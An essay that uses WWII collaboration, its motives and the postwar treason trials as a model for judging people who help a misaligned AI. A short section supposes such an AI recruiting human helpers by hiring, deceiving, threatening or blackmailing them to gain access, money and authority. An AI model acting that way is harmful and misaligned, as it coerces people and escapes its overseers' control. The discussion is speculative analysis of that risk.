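# Wartime collaboration and postwar trials as a model for judging people who help a misaligned AI

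## What counts as collaboration, and why compare it with helping an AI?

Wartime collaboration is help that people of an occupied country give to the occupier. The best-known cases come from the Second World War, when Germany, Japan and their allies held territory with hundreds of millions of inhabitants and ran much of it through local officials, policemen, managers and workers. After the Axis defeat, the liberated countries executed some of these helpers, imprisoned many, and took jobs and civic rights away from many more. Together, these trials, dismissals and civic penalties are called the purge. The essay *Collaboration with the Third Reich* cites the historian István Deák's estimate that postwar courts investigated one adult man in twenty for treason, war crimes or collaboration.

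The people under investigation had little in common. Some had volunteered for the SS, while others had kept their desk jobs in the town hall, taken paid work pouring concrete for German coastal defences, or obeyed orders at gunpoint. Judges needed some way to tell them apart, and the grades they worked out are the reason to return to this history now. The same problem would arise if an AI system with harmful goals of its own acted through people. Few writers have drawn that comparison and none appears to have developed it, so the application to AI is much more speculative than the history.

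### Collaboration, collaborationism and accommodation

An occupation is control of a territory by a foreign power that has not lawfully acquired it. Occupations are very old, but the present meaning of "collaboration" goes back only to 1940. That October Marshal Philippe Pétain, who led France after its defeat, met Hitler at the railway station in Montoire. A few days later he told the French on the radio that he was taking the path of collaboration. In French the word then meant little more than working together, and it came to mean betrayal only later. According to *Collaboration with the Third Reich*, leading Nazis avoided the word because they did not want to give the French any illusion of equality.

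Historians still disagree about how broadly to define collaboration. Lemmes (2008), in *Collaboration in Wartime France, 1940-1944*, reserves the word for cooperation that is at least partly voluntary and goes beyond seeking a bare *modus vivendi*. That definition suits a historian who already knows what happened, but it is premature for someone who has to judge the helpers, because whether a person acted freely is often in dispute. The wider definition, help to the occupier whatever the motive, leaves that question open. The Slovenian historian Mlakar (2007), in *Ideološke osnove kolaboracije v Evropi med drugo svetovno vojno*, a survey of the ideological roots of collaboration in Europe, describes two French manufacturers who show why this matters. By his account, Renault voluntarily offered to build tanks for the Germans, while Michelin was in touch with the resistance but also had to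 deal with the occupation authorities to run his business. Both men helped, but a court would want to know much more before treating them alike.

Discussions of collaboration in France usually start with the distinction that the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann drew in 1968 between state collaboration and collaborationism. According to the summary of his article in EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, state collaboration rests on necessity. A government or administration works with the occupier to maintain public order and economic life, which both sides want. The collaboration is involuntary if the government or administration reluctantly accepts the situation, and voluntary if it tries to gain something from it. The Belgian secretaries-general, the top civil servants of the ministries, are a fair example of the involuntary kind. Mlakar relates that the cabinet authorised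 them to carry on when it left the country in 1940. Pétain's Vichy regime collaborated voluntarily, hoping to keep French territory whole, and it also used the defeat to set up a dictatorship.

Collaborationism is the choice of individuals, and Hoffmann divided it further into a servile kind and an ideological kind. Servile collaborationists served the occupier for comfort or advantage. A reviewer in The Spectator (1997) mentions several thousand offers of service from small businessmen, whose tone now seems "nauseatingly obsequious". Marcel Déat, a former socialist who had taught philosophy, was an ideological collaborationist. He agreed with Nazism and entered the Vichy government late in the war because the Germans pressed for it. Historians now mostly keep the word "collaborationism" for people like Déat, who shared the occupier's cause and wanted it to win. This narrower use is clearer,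 because a judge would face quite a different case with a shopkeeper who only wanted a contract. Many of the most extreme collaborationists believed that they were acting as patriots, as EHNE notes.

Most people instead practised accommodation, which means adjusting to the occupier to go on living and working, without supporting its cause. The term goes back to the Dutch historians Ernst Kossmann and Hans Blom. The historian Philippe Burrin applied the idea to France. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his *France Under the Germans*, he concluded that most French citizens took this expedient and sometimes profitable path, somewhere between collaboration and resistance.

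In practice, people had fairly exact ideas about how far accommodation could go. *Collaboration with the Third Reich* draws on Robert Gildea's study of occupied France, which describes informal rules that most people respected. They could drink with a German in a bar but not invite him home. A firm could accept a German army contract if the employer did not drive his workers too hard or press them to go and work in Germany. Cheating the Germans on a small scale counted as cunning, but making large black-market deals that left the neighbours short was considered wrong. These rules gave the family and the town clear priority over the nation.

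Accommodation still helped the Germans. Mlakar points out that a population that cared only about its own survival and the normal running of public life already suited the occupier well. Defining collaboration as any help to the occupier would therefore include nearly everybody.

In *Life with the Enemy*, the Swiss historian and journalist Werner Rings tried to classify collaboration across Europe. He distinguished four types by how far a person or group identified with Nazism. *Collaboration with the Third Reich* supplies examples of these types.

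- Tactical collaborators pretended to cooperate and did not really want to help Germany. The Danish government belongs here.
- Neutral collaborators had no political programme and adapted because life had to go on, like the French and Belgian civil servants who stayed in their posts.
- Conditional collaborators accepted part of the ideology and kept their reservations. The Netherlands Union, a mass movement that had some 800,000 members six months after its foundation, despised the Dutch Nazi party, yet it accepted adaptation to the occupation and hoped for a compromise peace.
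- Unconditional collaborators agreed with Nazism entirely. Léon Degrelle, a Belgian fascist, raised a legion of French-speaking volunteers and fought at its head on the Eastern Front.

By the essay's figures, unconditional collaboration had the support of less than two percent of the population, while neutral collaboration involved tens of millions of people. Degrelle's case suggests that even full agreement could gain little. Mlakar reports that in December 1944, at a meeting of European National Socialists in Vienna, Degrelle asked the leaders what they were fighting for, not just against, and got no answer.

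Kirkus Reviews called Rings's *Life with the Enemy* murky and criticized its scholarship. The reviewer also objected to the book's claim that most Europeans collaborated, which is true only if collaboration means going along, "a big 'if'". The objection seems right, and it is a good reason to keep "accommodation" as a separate word for going along.

A more serious problem with using the four types to assign blame is that Rings measured belief, which is only part of what makes a person guilty. Anton Mussert, the leader of the Dutch Nazi party, counts as only a conditional collaborator because he did not want his country to become a German province. So does Vidkun Quisling of Norway, whose surname now means "traitor". The tactical type includes both the Danish cabinet and many of the Jewish Councils, which the Germans made Jewish communities set up to carry out German orders. Council members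 had far less room to refuse than a minister in Copenhagen, but a scale of sympathy for the occupier cannot show that difference. It also leaves out what a person did and what he knew about the consequences.

### How the occupations differed

How much freedom of action people had depended first of all on where they lived. Denmark's king and government accepted a German offer and went on governing under supervision until 1943. France signed an armistice, and the Vichy government administered the country alongside a German army that at first occupied only the north and the Atlantic coast. Norway's king and ministers went into exile in London, and Quisling became minister-president in February 1942. The Dutch and Belgian ministers also left for London, while their officials stayed behind under a German civil commissioner in the Netherlands and a military administration in Belgium. Poland and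 the occupied Soviet lands fared far worse. Roshwald, in *Occupied*, a comparative history of Axis rule in Europe and Asia, describes open exploitation from the start, by occupiers who thought the inhabitants racially incapable of even token self-government and fit only for enslavement or mass starvation. Japan presented itself as the liberator of Asia from European empires and preferred to rule through local elites, as in the puppet state of Manchukuo from 1932 and later under Wang Jingwei's government in Nanjing and José Laurel's in the Philippines. Its forces still answered resistance with atrocities, most notoriously in China.

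The occupier decided what sort of help it would accept, and the Germans chose on fairly practical grounds. As long as the established elites would maintain order and deliver goods, the Germans had little interest in handing power to local extremists. They even turned away some small fascist groups, including ones in Poland and Denmark, and preferred to govern by themselves or with people who had a real following. Mlakar adds that in Eastern Europe they allowed collaboration only as a manoeuvre, and that the collaborators there would have had to disappear as an independent force if Germany had won. In the West, Nazi leaders were wary of political collaborators because a partner might expect something in return after the war.

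The terms of collaboration also got worse with time. Jacques Benoist-Méchin, a Vichy minister, later explained that France after the defeat could work against the conqueror, for him or with him, and that working with him promised a tolerable life. In the summer of 1940, people could still tell working with Germany from working for it. Then Germany invaded the Soviet Union and began to demand more food, weapons and labour from everyone. By 1943 it was taking half of France's non-agricultural production. *Collaboration with the Third Reich* notes the irony that, after the German defeat at Stalingrad, people who had cooperated so that France would survive were working more and more for a German victory just as it became less likely. Someone could keep the same job and opinions from 1940 to 1944 and end up doing something much worse than he had agreed to.

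In the borderlands between Germany and the Soviet Union, even abstaining from collaboration was hard. Roshwald cites Timothy Snyder's observation that the territory changed hands so often that practically every inhabitant had to give in to some extent to at least one occupier. He also discusses an objection from Timothy Brook, a historian of wartime China, that defining collaboration as treachery assumes the nation-state is the only legitimate object of loyalty. This objection also bears on the AI case, because disloyalty to a nation is probably not the main thing wrong with helping a hostile machine.

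### Why a misaligned AI would need people

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Developers train a modern system rather than writing its goals line by line. They adjust it repeatedly until its behaviour scores well on tasks they have chosen. A system may score well because it pursues the goals they intended, or because it has picked up some other goal that happens to produce the same behaviour during training. The scores alone do not distinguish the two, and the difference might show only later, when the system is more capable or has more freedom to act. A misaligned system could still be very competent at achieving its goals.

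It would still be software, though, so it would depend on people in several ways. Somebody has to power, cool and repair the building that houses its chips. It might earn or steal money online, but banks ask who the account holder is. The law does not treat it as a person, so a human has to own the company, sign the lease or hold the public office. People also hold much of the access that matters, such as keys, passwords and the trust of colleagues. Better robots would reduce this dependence, but nobody knows how fast. As long as some of it remained, the system would have a use for human help, whether it hired people, deceived them, threatened them or won them over.

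Helping a misaligned AI resembles collaborating with an occupier because in both cases a powerful outsider with hostile aims works through local helpers, who differ in their motives, in what they know and in how free they are to refuse. According to EHNE, the cooperation of occupied and allied countries was indispensable to the German war effort, and a crime on the scale of the Holocaust was possible only with the help of governments and individuals. If the comparison holds, an AI would presumably, like the Germans, care less about admirers than about people with useful authority or access. The comparison is weakest on what helpers know, since a Frenchman who built fortifications for the German army knew whose army it was, while someone who runs errands for an AI might not know who they are working for.

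For this reason it helps to have a word that does not settle the verdict in advance. An AI accomplice, in the sense meant here, is any person whose acts help a misaligned AI, before anyone has decided whether he is to blame. (In criminal law the word already implies guilt. Here it does not.) Six imagined accomplices will serve as test cases once the historical grades are on the table:

- A courier takes delivery jobs from a client he met online and does not know that the client is an AI.
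- The manager of a data centre keeps it supplied with power and spare parts after she has begun to suspect what is running there.
- A technician opens a restricted network because the AI threatens to expose a secret that would ruin him.
- An official signs the orders that the AI drafts, because he thinks that anyone who replaced him would do more harm.
- A believer holds that the AI ought to win and recruits others to its side.
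- A profiteer informs on the AI's opponents for money.

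## Why did people collaborate?

Real collaborators seldom had a single clear motive, though an imaginary accomplice can. Historians usually sort their reasons into ideology, opportunism and coercion, and often add the belief that Germany or Japan had already won. These distinctions matter to a judge because most people would blame a man who betrayed his neighbour for a reward more than one who did it with a gun at his head. But telling the two apart afterwards takes good evidence, and for most collaborators there is little of it.

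### Ideology

Anti-communism probably brought more people to the German side than love of Germany did. In France it predated the occupation. *Heroes and Villains* (Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues, 2020) reports that the refrain "rather Hitler than Blum" spread on the French right in the late 1930s. Léon Blum, a Jewish socialist, had become premier in 1936 at the head of the left-wing Popular Front, with communist support. The study also found more collaborators from places where left and right had both already polled well in 1914, which suggests that old domestic quarrels influenced the choice to collaborate.

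For people who thought this way, the German invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 made collaboration look like a common European cause. Frenchmen went east in the Legion of French Volunteers Against Bolshevism. About 6,000 Danes served in the Waffen-SS, the fighting branch of the SS, and a large share were members of the small Danish Nazi party. Having joined the party before the war is fairly good evidence of belief, because membership brought hardly any advantage until the Germans arrived. But the Danish government allowed army officers to join the first volunteer corps, and an officer who did so may have thought he was serving Denmark.

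Antisemitism is easiest to see as a motive where people did more than the occupier asked. Vichy issued its first statute against the Jews in October 1940. According to the historian Robert Paxton, cited by Cagé and colleagues, the Germans did not press the French to take part in the Final Solution until 1942, so German pressure cannot explain the early measures. The same test works for individuals, up to a point. Fear of refusing might explain why a policeman arrested people on a German list, but not why he added names of his own. Even then, his motive could have been promotion rather than hatred.

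National feeling could lead people to resist or to collaborate. In *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018) use a historical case study of France, which yields no effect size, to dispute the expectation that a proud nation will resist a conqueror. They argue that political leaders connect nationalism to their other goals, so people can draw very different conclusions from it. France had plenty of national pride in 1940 and, they point out, opportunities to go on fighting, but Vichy still collaborated. The explanation seems plausible for Vichy's leaders. Many of them had wanted to remake France on authoritarian lines for years, and an armistice gave them a chance to do it that a government in exile would not have had.

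Some Vichy officials acted on their patriotism by working against Germany. French counter-intelligence arrested about 2,000 German spies between 1940 and 1942, according to a review in Reviews in History of Simon Kitson's book on Vichy's hunt for Nazi spies. The French executed several dozen of them. The same services also worked against the communists and the followers of Charles de Gaulle, the general who had gone on fighting from London. An officer could pursue both the Germans and their enemies without changing his views.

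Nationalists in South-East Asia had a simpler case for collaborating, because their previous rulers were foreigners too. The nationalists' help was conditional from the start. Aung San's army entered Burma alongside the Japanese in 1942 to end British rule, and turned on the Japanese in March 1945.

### Gain, and the letter to the police

People also collaborated out of ambition or greed. The Germans and their local partners had contracts and official posts to hand out, along with the homes and businesses they had taken from Jews. One of the clearest cases is the Henneicke Column, a group of a few dozen Dutchmen who hunted Jews in hiding in 1943. They received a bounty of seven and a half guilders for each person they brought in, on top of their wages, and delivered about 8,000 people within months. Many of them also belonged to the Dutch Nazi party, so money may not have been their only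 motive.

Most people who used the occupation for their own ends did so in a much smaller way, by denouncing someone to the police or the Germans. This took one letter, often unsigned. The writer did not have to join anything or share the occupier's views, yet the letter could send a family to its death. It could also settle a quarrel over an inheritance, remove a rival for a job or empty a flat that the writer wanted. Denouncers are therefore hard to grade by how deeply they committed themselves, since they could do enormous harm in an afternoon and then go back to ordinary life.

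The letters are also poor evidence of motive, because their writers wanted the police to act. The police would respond to a report that a neighbour was sheltering Jews or listening to the BBC, but not to a complaint that he owed somebody money. A writer with a private grudge therefore had good reason to put it in political language, and a convinced Nazi would have used much the same words. Some informers must have had both motives. After the war the incentive reversed, and an informer on trial was better off describing a political act as a family quarrel that had escalated.

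### Hunger and the Trawniki guards

Coercion ranged from direct threats to conditions in which almost any offer was hard to refuse. The guards from Trawniki, a village in occupied Poland, are among the hardest cases of the second kind. The Nazis set up a camp there for captured Soviet soldiers in July 1941. The Anne Frank House's *Trawniki* explains that they offered prisoners a way out of captivity if they would work for the SS. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the SS and police trained 2,500 guards there between September 1941 and September 1942, virtually all of them former Soviet prisoners of war. Trawniki men later served at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, where the Germans murdered Jews with gas.

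The prisoners' choice can only be judged against the conditions they were leaving. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the Germans let over three million captured Soviet soldiers die, most of them from hunger and cold. In Belorussia the only shelters were pavilions with roofs but no walls. By the winter of 1941, starvation and disease were killing prisoners in enormous numbers. A man who refused the SS could expect to return to those conditions, so the SS didn't need to threaten to shoot him.

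Hunger probably does not explain everything. The first recruits arrived at the beginning of September 1941, some months before the death rate peaked. The SS also chose whom to ask. The Holocaust Historical Society's *Trawniki Labour Camp* quotes orders telling the teams that screened the prisoners to look for men who "appear especially reliable". According to the Anne Frank House, the men who accepted were mainly anti-communist and antisemitic Ukrainians, Latvians and Lithuanians. They may have accepted out of conviction, or the SS may have made the offer mostly to men it expected to have the right convictions. There is no record of how starving Russians whom the SS never asked would have answered.

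As the war went worse for Germany and the supply of prisoners dwindled, the SS began recruiting civilians. The camp trained over 5,000 men in all. The civilians were not starving in captivity, although some may have joined to escape forced labour in Germany. If they did the same work as the former prisoners, then hunger in captivity cannot be the only reason the SS found people to do it, though it could still be the whole reason a particular prisoner signed up.

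Signing up and serving are also separate acts. Starvation may well account for the day a prisoner put on the uniform. It is a weaker explanation of what he did a year later, when he had regular food, pay and a rifle. Some guards deserted, others stayed to the end, and those who stayed may have done so from fear, comfort or conviction. (How much of this should count as duress, the legal defence of acting under threat, is a further question.)

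### The belief that Germany had won

Many people who chose to collaborate in 1940 thought the war was practically over. Historians often explain Pétain's choice this way. He and those around him believed a German victory was inevitable, while de Gaulle was calling on French soldiers to join him and fight on.

Someone who believes that Germany has won still needs a reason to help it, so the belief is not quite a motive, but it changes how people act on their motives. An ambitious official who expects the new order to last will look for a career in it. A frightened one sees no rescue coming, and a patriot may settle for the best terms he can get.

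If this belief had been the main reason people collaborated, collaboration should have faded as Germany began to lose, and to some extent it did. French censors read some 300,000 letters a week and estimated from them that 20 to 30 percent of the population still supported state collaboration after the Allied landing in North Africa in November 1942. The figure is rough, because people who suspect that a censor reads their mail may not write what they think. Support for Pétain himself seems to have been higher and lasted longer.

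The people who joined late are harder to explain. In early 1943, around the time of the German surrender at Stalingrad, Vichy founded the Milice, a militia that hunted Jews, resistance fighters and men dodging forced labour in Germany. Frenchmen were still joining the Waffen-SS in 1944. Few of these late recruits can have thought they were joining the winning side. Opportunity presumably played a part in their choices, whatever they expected of the war. In the data of Cagé and colleagues, there were 6 to 7 percent fewer listed collaborators per head in the zone that Vichy governed than in the German-occupied zone, perhaps because the Vichy zone had fewer Germans to work for.

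### Pétain's old soldiers

Joseph Darnand, who led the Milice, does not fit any of these motives neatly. He won medals for fighting the Germans in the First World War and again in 1940. He escaped from a prisoner-of-war camp, swore revenge on the Nazis and made overtures to the Resistance as late as 1943. Two years later he was in Germany in a Waffen-SS uniform, and France executed him for his crimes. The one fairly constant thing in his career was his connection to Pétain, under whom his regiment had served at Verdun in 1916 and who gave him a medal in 1918.

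Cagé and colleagues asked whether a similar attachment had led other people to collaborate. The American Economic Review published a revised version of their study in 2023. The study is an ambitious attempt to measure a cause of collaboration, and it has received serious criticism.

The study relies on the French army's practice of rotating infantry regiments in and out of Verdun to keep them from collapsing. Pétain commanded there from 26 February to 1 May 1916, and other generals followed him. The paper argues that the timing of a regiment's turn at the front was unrelated to the politics of the places that had raised it. Municipalities whose regiments served under Pétain had voted much like the rest in 1914, and they lost a similar share of their men in the war. If they later produced more collaborators, service under Pétain is a plausible cause.

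The count of collaborators comes from a French military intelligence list with 95,314 names. It includes nearly 18,000 members of the RNP, Marcel Déat's party, as well as 15,404 men of the Milice and 5,274 people who worked for the Gestapo. The authors matched the names to the 34,947 municipalities of France and fitted a regression, which in simplified form looks like this:

$$\log\frac{C_i+1}{N_i+1}=\alpha+\beta V_i+\gamma P_i+\text{controls}_i+\varepsilon_i$$

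Here *C* is the number of listed collaborators from municipality *i* and *N* is its population in 1936. *V* is the share of its regiments that fought at Verdun under any commander, and *P* is the share that fought there under Pétain. The controls include the department (the French administrative district), the 1914 vote, the population before the First World War and the war's death toll. The main coefficient, γ, was 0.069 with a standard error of 0.019, so a municipality whose regiments had all served under Pétain at Verdun had about 7 percent more collaborators per head. Service at Verdun after he had left made no measurable difference, nor did service under him before Verdun or under Ferdinand Foch, another celebrated marshal, who died in 1929.

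The paper then looks at the motives behind the number. If the veterans had used their connection to Pétain to make money, the effect should be largest for economic collaboration, and if the battle had brutalised them, it should be largest in the armed groups. It was about the same for both, and for party members. It also appeared among women and people too young to have fought, although the list gives a date of birth for only 29 percent of its names. Collaborators who had moved house were somewhat more likely than expected to come from one of Pétain's municipalities, which may mean they brought an attitude with them. The paper concludes that the veterans made Pétain's authoritarian politics respectable among their neighbours.

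This part of the argument seems weaker than the design. Only 1,550 people on the list count as economic collaborators, which is a small number for testing whether greed motivated people. The organisation someone joined is also poor evidence of why he joined. A young man might have entered the Milice because he hated communists, because it paid, or because it kept him out of a German factory.

Pétain's municipalities raised 8 percent fewer of the civilian Resistance fighters who took up arms late in the war, as one would expect. But they raised more members of the early intelligence and escape networks, and more of the soldiers who followed de Gaulle, who had himself served under Pétain. Perhaps the shared past helped people to organise for either side.

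French historians objected mainly to the data. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) set out their case and the reply in a blog post also titled *Heroes and Villains*. By 1916 heavy losses had mixed up the regiments. In the historians' example, only a tenth of the 1914 class infantrymen who were recruited through Châteauroux and died by the end of 1916 were serving in the town's own regiment when they died. The list of names is also odd. It includes 9,403 of the French Popular Party's estimated 40,000 to 50,000 members. The paper *Heroes and Villains* credits the list to Colonel Paul Paillole, who had worked in Vichy's counter-intelligence before he joined the Free French, but the historians see no sign that he was behind it.

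The authors replied that the mixing of regiments would only dilute the effect, so the real effect must be larger than 7 percent. Gelman points out that mixing shrinks the effect but not the noise or any other differences between the regions, so a positive result becomes more likely to reflect the noise or those differences. He also distrusts the list, which averages 2.42 names per municipality. That is presumably a small part of the true number, and people from Pétain's municipalities may have been more likely to end up on the list.

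The regression also has a statistical problem. It adds one to the number of collaborators in each place so that it can include places with none on the list, but the outcome for those places then depends only on population. A model designed for counts that cluster, as they would if collaborators recruited one another, gives an estimate of about 9 percent, with a 95 percent interval from slightly below zero to a little over 20 percent. David Weakliem, whom Gelman quotes, concluded that there was "only weak evidence, at best" for an effect on the number of collaborators.

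The results on voting do not depend on the list and are probably more reliable. In the first round of the 1936 election, the right's vote was 7.7 percent higher in Pétain's municipalities than in comparable places. Two days before the second round, Pétain gave a front-page interview against the left, and his municipalities swung further to the right. His old soldiers and their neighbours probably listened to him more than other people did. It is much less certain that this turned many of them into collaborators. Even if the study's estimate is correct, it compares places rather than people, and 7 percent more collaborators in Pétain's municipalities would still mean that most collaboration had other causes.

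### What collaborators said about themselves

Two days before his execution, Darnand wrote to de Gaulle about the men of the Milice: "Their only mistake is to have been faithful to a great soldier." The letter fits the loyalty explanation but may not be reliable evidence for it. Darnand was defending his men to a general who had also served under Pétain, and loyalty to Pétain was about the most respectable motive he could have offered.

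Much of the evidence on motive is flawed because investigators got it from people who knew that their liberty or their lives depended on their answers. Defendants had good reason to talk about hunger, threats and worry for their families, and to play down belief and profit. Officials claimed that they had stayed in their posts to prevent something worse. Trawniki guards whom the Soviets caught described the prison camps to interrogators who were looking for traitors and had their own idea of what a confession should contain.

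The statements may still be true. The camps were places of mass starvation, and a man who enlisted to get out of one would have told the same story as a man who enlisted for other reasons and needed an excuse.

Papers from the occupation itself tend to exaggerate enthusiasm. An applicant to the SS had to sound convinced, and the French businessmen who sent the Germans fawning offers of service wanted business orders. A court might therefore have one document in which a man exaggerated his enthusiasm in 1941 and another in which he denied it in 1945.

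The most useful evidence of motive is what someone said or did against their own interest at the time. Examples include a fascist party card from years before the invasion, a denunciation that brought its author nothing, and a warning that someone in German pay took a risk to give. No such evidence exists for most defendants.

Motives also changed during service. A guard who had enlisted for food could come to enjoy his power over prisoners, or to believe what he heard about them because it made the work easier to bear. Others joined out of conviction, lost it, and stayed because leaving was dangerous. A man asked about his motives four years later might no longer have known why he joined.

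### What ideology, gain and fear leave out

One way to test the usual division of motives into survival, profit and belief is to ask what would have had to be different for a person to refuse. A Soviet prisoner who was properly fed might have stayed where he was. Without the bounty, some of the Dutch Jew-hunters would have found other work. The committed Danish Nazi would have gone east regardless. The division helps a judge with people like these because it bears on whether they could have refused and whether they would do it again. It works less well for someone who had two motives that would each have been enough, and for a good many people the test reveals none of the three.

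Some officials helped the occupier simply by continuing to do their jobs. *Initial choices and conditions* recounts that in 1937–38 the Dutch government, preparing for a possible occupation, adopted guidelines for the country's leadership. In broad terms, these expected officials to stay at their posts as long as their work helped the population more than the enemy. A registrar who went to work the week after the surrender did so because he always had and because his own government had asked him to, rather than out of ideology, greed or fear. The population register he maintained later helped the Germans find Jews.

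Timothy Brook found a related pattern in the Yangzi delta, which the Japanese army overran in late 1937. In many towns the leading figures had fled. Japanese "pacification" teams looked for local men to form committees, and those who came forward were often lesser figures who now had a chance to gain influence. They had to bring in rice, bury the dead and restore some order in the streets. Some used their position to make money or to act against local rivals. But any town government would have had to do much of the same work after a battle, and Brook warns against reading a grand political decision into it. His sources are also slanted, since the Japanese teams wanted to report willing partners and Chinese patriots wanted to expose traitors.

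Small first steps matter at least as much as habit. In 1940 Vichy set up a veterans' legion, which looked respectable for any ex-serviceman to join. The keener members joined its order service, which Vichy turned into the Milice in 1943. A man who joined the legion could therefore end up hunting his neighbours in the Milice without ever having decided to do so.

Cagé and colleagues suggest why such people found it hard to turn back. A veteran of Verdun owed part of his standing to a battle that everyone associated with Pétain. If Pétain was a traitor, that standing would suffer, and the more the veteran had done for Pétain since, the more he stood to lose by admitting it. The same reasoning applies to collaborators with no connection to Verdun. Once a man has informed on a neighbour, he has more to lose if the occupier is defeated, whether he informed from conviction, for money or under threat.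 A judge who asks only why he started would miss this. His reasons for starting, for continuing and for doing more than anyone demanded could all be different.

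## On what legal footing were collaborators tried?

Lawmakers had written prewar treason laws mainly to punish spies and deserters. They assumed a front line with a working state behind it, whose orders a loyal citizen could follow. Much of occupied Europe had no such state for four or five years. A mayor might meet German officers every week to get coal for the town, and it was unclear whether that counted as dealing with the enemy. The old codes were even less help with someone who had joined a party the Germans favoured. Where an old article did apply, it often carried the death penalty, which was far too harsh for most of the people involved.

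The liberated countries could make do with existing law, or they could pass retroactive laws, which punish acts committed before the laws existed. Most did some of both, and a few tried to present their retroactive laws as something else.

### Stretching the old articles

For serious cases, the French provisional government under de Gaulle relied on the treason articles of the existing penal code, last amended in 1939. Article 75 set the death penalty for any French citizen who, in wartime, kept up "intelligence" with a foreign power to help it against France. Prosecutors could apply it to acts after the June 1940 armistice only if France had still been at war. The government held that it had been, because the armistice had only stopped the fighting and there was no peace treaty. On this view, someone who helped Germany in 1943 was helping an enemy in wartime.

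This reading of the law is sound, but it fits badly with what people heard in 1941, when their head of state was recommending collaboration. Prosecutors also interpreted the word "intelligence" broadly. They charged the writer Robert Brasillach under Article 75 largely for what he had published, and a firing squad shot him in February 1945. Using an old article formally avoids retroactivity, but an unexpected reading of an old law can surprise a defendant about as much as a new law would. A journalist who looked up the penal code in 1941 might not have realised that the article applied to him.

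Belgium's existing law was better suited to trying collaborators, because Germany had also occupied most of the country in the First World War, and in 1917 the Belgian government had added articles on political collaboration and denunciation to the penal code. In December 1942 the Belgian government in London widened several of the treason articles, so people who had acted before then could object to the wider wording.

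### The decrees from London

The Norwegian government went into exile with a broad authorisation from parliament, which it used to make criminal law. *The Penalty of 'Loss of Civil Rights' during the Norwegian Treason Trials* follows one penalty through three of the government's decrees. On 3 October 1941 the ministers raised the maximum period for which a traitor could lose civil rights from ten years to life. They saw no difficulty in applying this to earlier acts, because they argued that civil rights were a "privilege" the state could withdraw from people who lacked the qualifications.

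Less than four months later, on 22 January 1942, the same government issued the so-called Quisling Decree. This made it a crime to belong to Nasjonal Samling (NS), Quisling's party, and required courts to strip members of a set of rights known as "public trust". The ministers now openly treated the loss of these rights as a punishment. The Ministry of Justice thought it might be as severe as three years in prison and would save the cost of the cells. This is hard to reconcile with calling the rights a privilege. If losing them is as bad as three years in prison, that label does not make it fair to remove them for something a person did before the decree.

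The leaders of the Home Front, the resistance inside Norway, drafted the third decree, and the exile government adopted it almost unchanged on 15 December 1944. The decree extended the loss of rights to crimes from any part of the occupation. The government's law committee feared that this might breach § 97 of the constitution, which forbids retroactive laws. The committee gave way partly because the Home Front by then had more authority than the ministers, and partly because it wanted to satisfy public feeling and prevent lynching.

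On 3 August 1945 the government dropped the wartime decree's rule that a prison sentence of more than six months must bring the full loss of public trust. It did so partly because it worried that the rule was unconstitutional, and explained that the decree had been mainly symbolic. A month later the Supreme Court considered the decree's most extreme provision, a ban on owning land, ships or company shares. The majority found that the exile government had had the power to enact the ban, but declined to impose it on the five defendants. Justice Edvin Alten dissented because he thought the ban departed too far from established principles of criminal law. Parliament turned the decrees into an ordinary Treason Act in 1947. The Max Planck Institute for Social Law and Social Policy, in an account of research on the trials, concedes that the decrees "sat uneasily with Norway’s pre-war legal principles".

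The Dutch government in London took a similar course with its decrees of December 1943. These mostly raised the penalties for existing crimes, and they brought back the death penalty, which the Netherlands had abolished for ordinary crimes in 1870. They also made it an offence to expose someone to persecution by the enemy, a provision aimed at denouncers. The decrees applied to the whole occupation, including the three and a half years before they were issued.

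### Denmark's open retroactivity

Denmark had no government in exile to issue decrees, because its king and ministers had stayed at home. Parliament took up a bill on 26 May 1945, three weeks after the liberation, and passed it four days later with 127 votes in favour and five abstentions. The law, dated 1 June, supplemented the criminal code. The consolidated text of 1946 is published in Retsinformation, the state's database of legislation. It covers acts from 9 April 1940, the day of the German invasion, regardless of the code's general rules on old and new law.

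Denmark's parliament could suspend the ban on retroactive punishment by an ordinary vote because the ban was in the criminal code, not the constitution. It is still in the code. In Legislationline's *The Criminal Code* (2005), an English translation, § 1 allows punishment only for acts punishable under a statute or entirely comparable to such acts. Parliament was at least honest about making an exception, so critics could argue about whether it was justified, but defendants could still be punished retroactively.

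### Indignity as a civic measure

For people whose conduct did not amount to treason, the French ordinance of 26 August 1944 created national indignity, a finding of disloyalty that stripped a person of civic and professional rights. According to the official reasons quoted by CorteX (2022), a French group that teaches critical thinking, someone guilty of marked antinational activity had lowered his own standing, "even without breaking an existing penal rule", and had become an unworthy citizen whose rights the state should restrict.

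On this theory, the court recognises a condition the person is in now rather than punishing an old act. WordDisk's *Indignité nationale*, an encyclopedia article, describes indignity as a state people entered through past acts, which need not have been crimes, and stayed in until punishment redeemed them. But this condition is hard to separate from punishment. A court made the finding after a trial, and an ordinance of December 1944 plainly called indignity a crime and attached a penalty to it. For someone who lost his profession this way, the effect would have been much the same as being punished for an old act.

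National indignity was still humane in one respect, because it gave courts a milder alternative to Article 75 for minor collaborators. De Gaulle's government also chose to apply it to past conduct. On 9 August the government had dissolved the Milice and several collaborationist parties, and had made maintaining or rebuilding them punishable by one to five years in prison. That was ordinary criminal law, which applied only to conduct from then on. Seventeen days later, the government made past membership of much the same groups a ground for national indignity.

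### No punishment without a prior law

An old legal maxim, "no crime and no punishment without a law," forbids retroactive punishment. People ought to be able to find out what is forbidden before they act. The maxim is also meant to stop whoever has just won power from inventing crimes to fit the people who lost it. That was a real danger in 1945, because the Home Front had drafted Norway's main decree and local liberation committees chose the jurors for France's new courts.

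Defenders of the purge replied that the acts were so plainly wrong that nobody needed a statute to know it. This is convincing for murder, torture and robbery, though hardly needed, because every prewar code already punished them. Often only the penalty was new. A Dane who tortured prisoners in 1944 knew he was committing a crime, but did not know he could be executed for it. Denunciation is harder, because telling the police something true about a neighbour is not normally an offence. But a person who reported a hidden Jewish family in 1943 knew that terrible things would happen to them, so the reply seems good enough there too. It is much weaker for a manufacturer who accepted a German order to keep his workers employed, or for someone who argued in 1940 that France should make the best of defeat.

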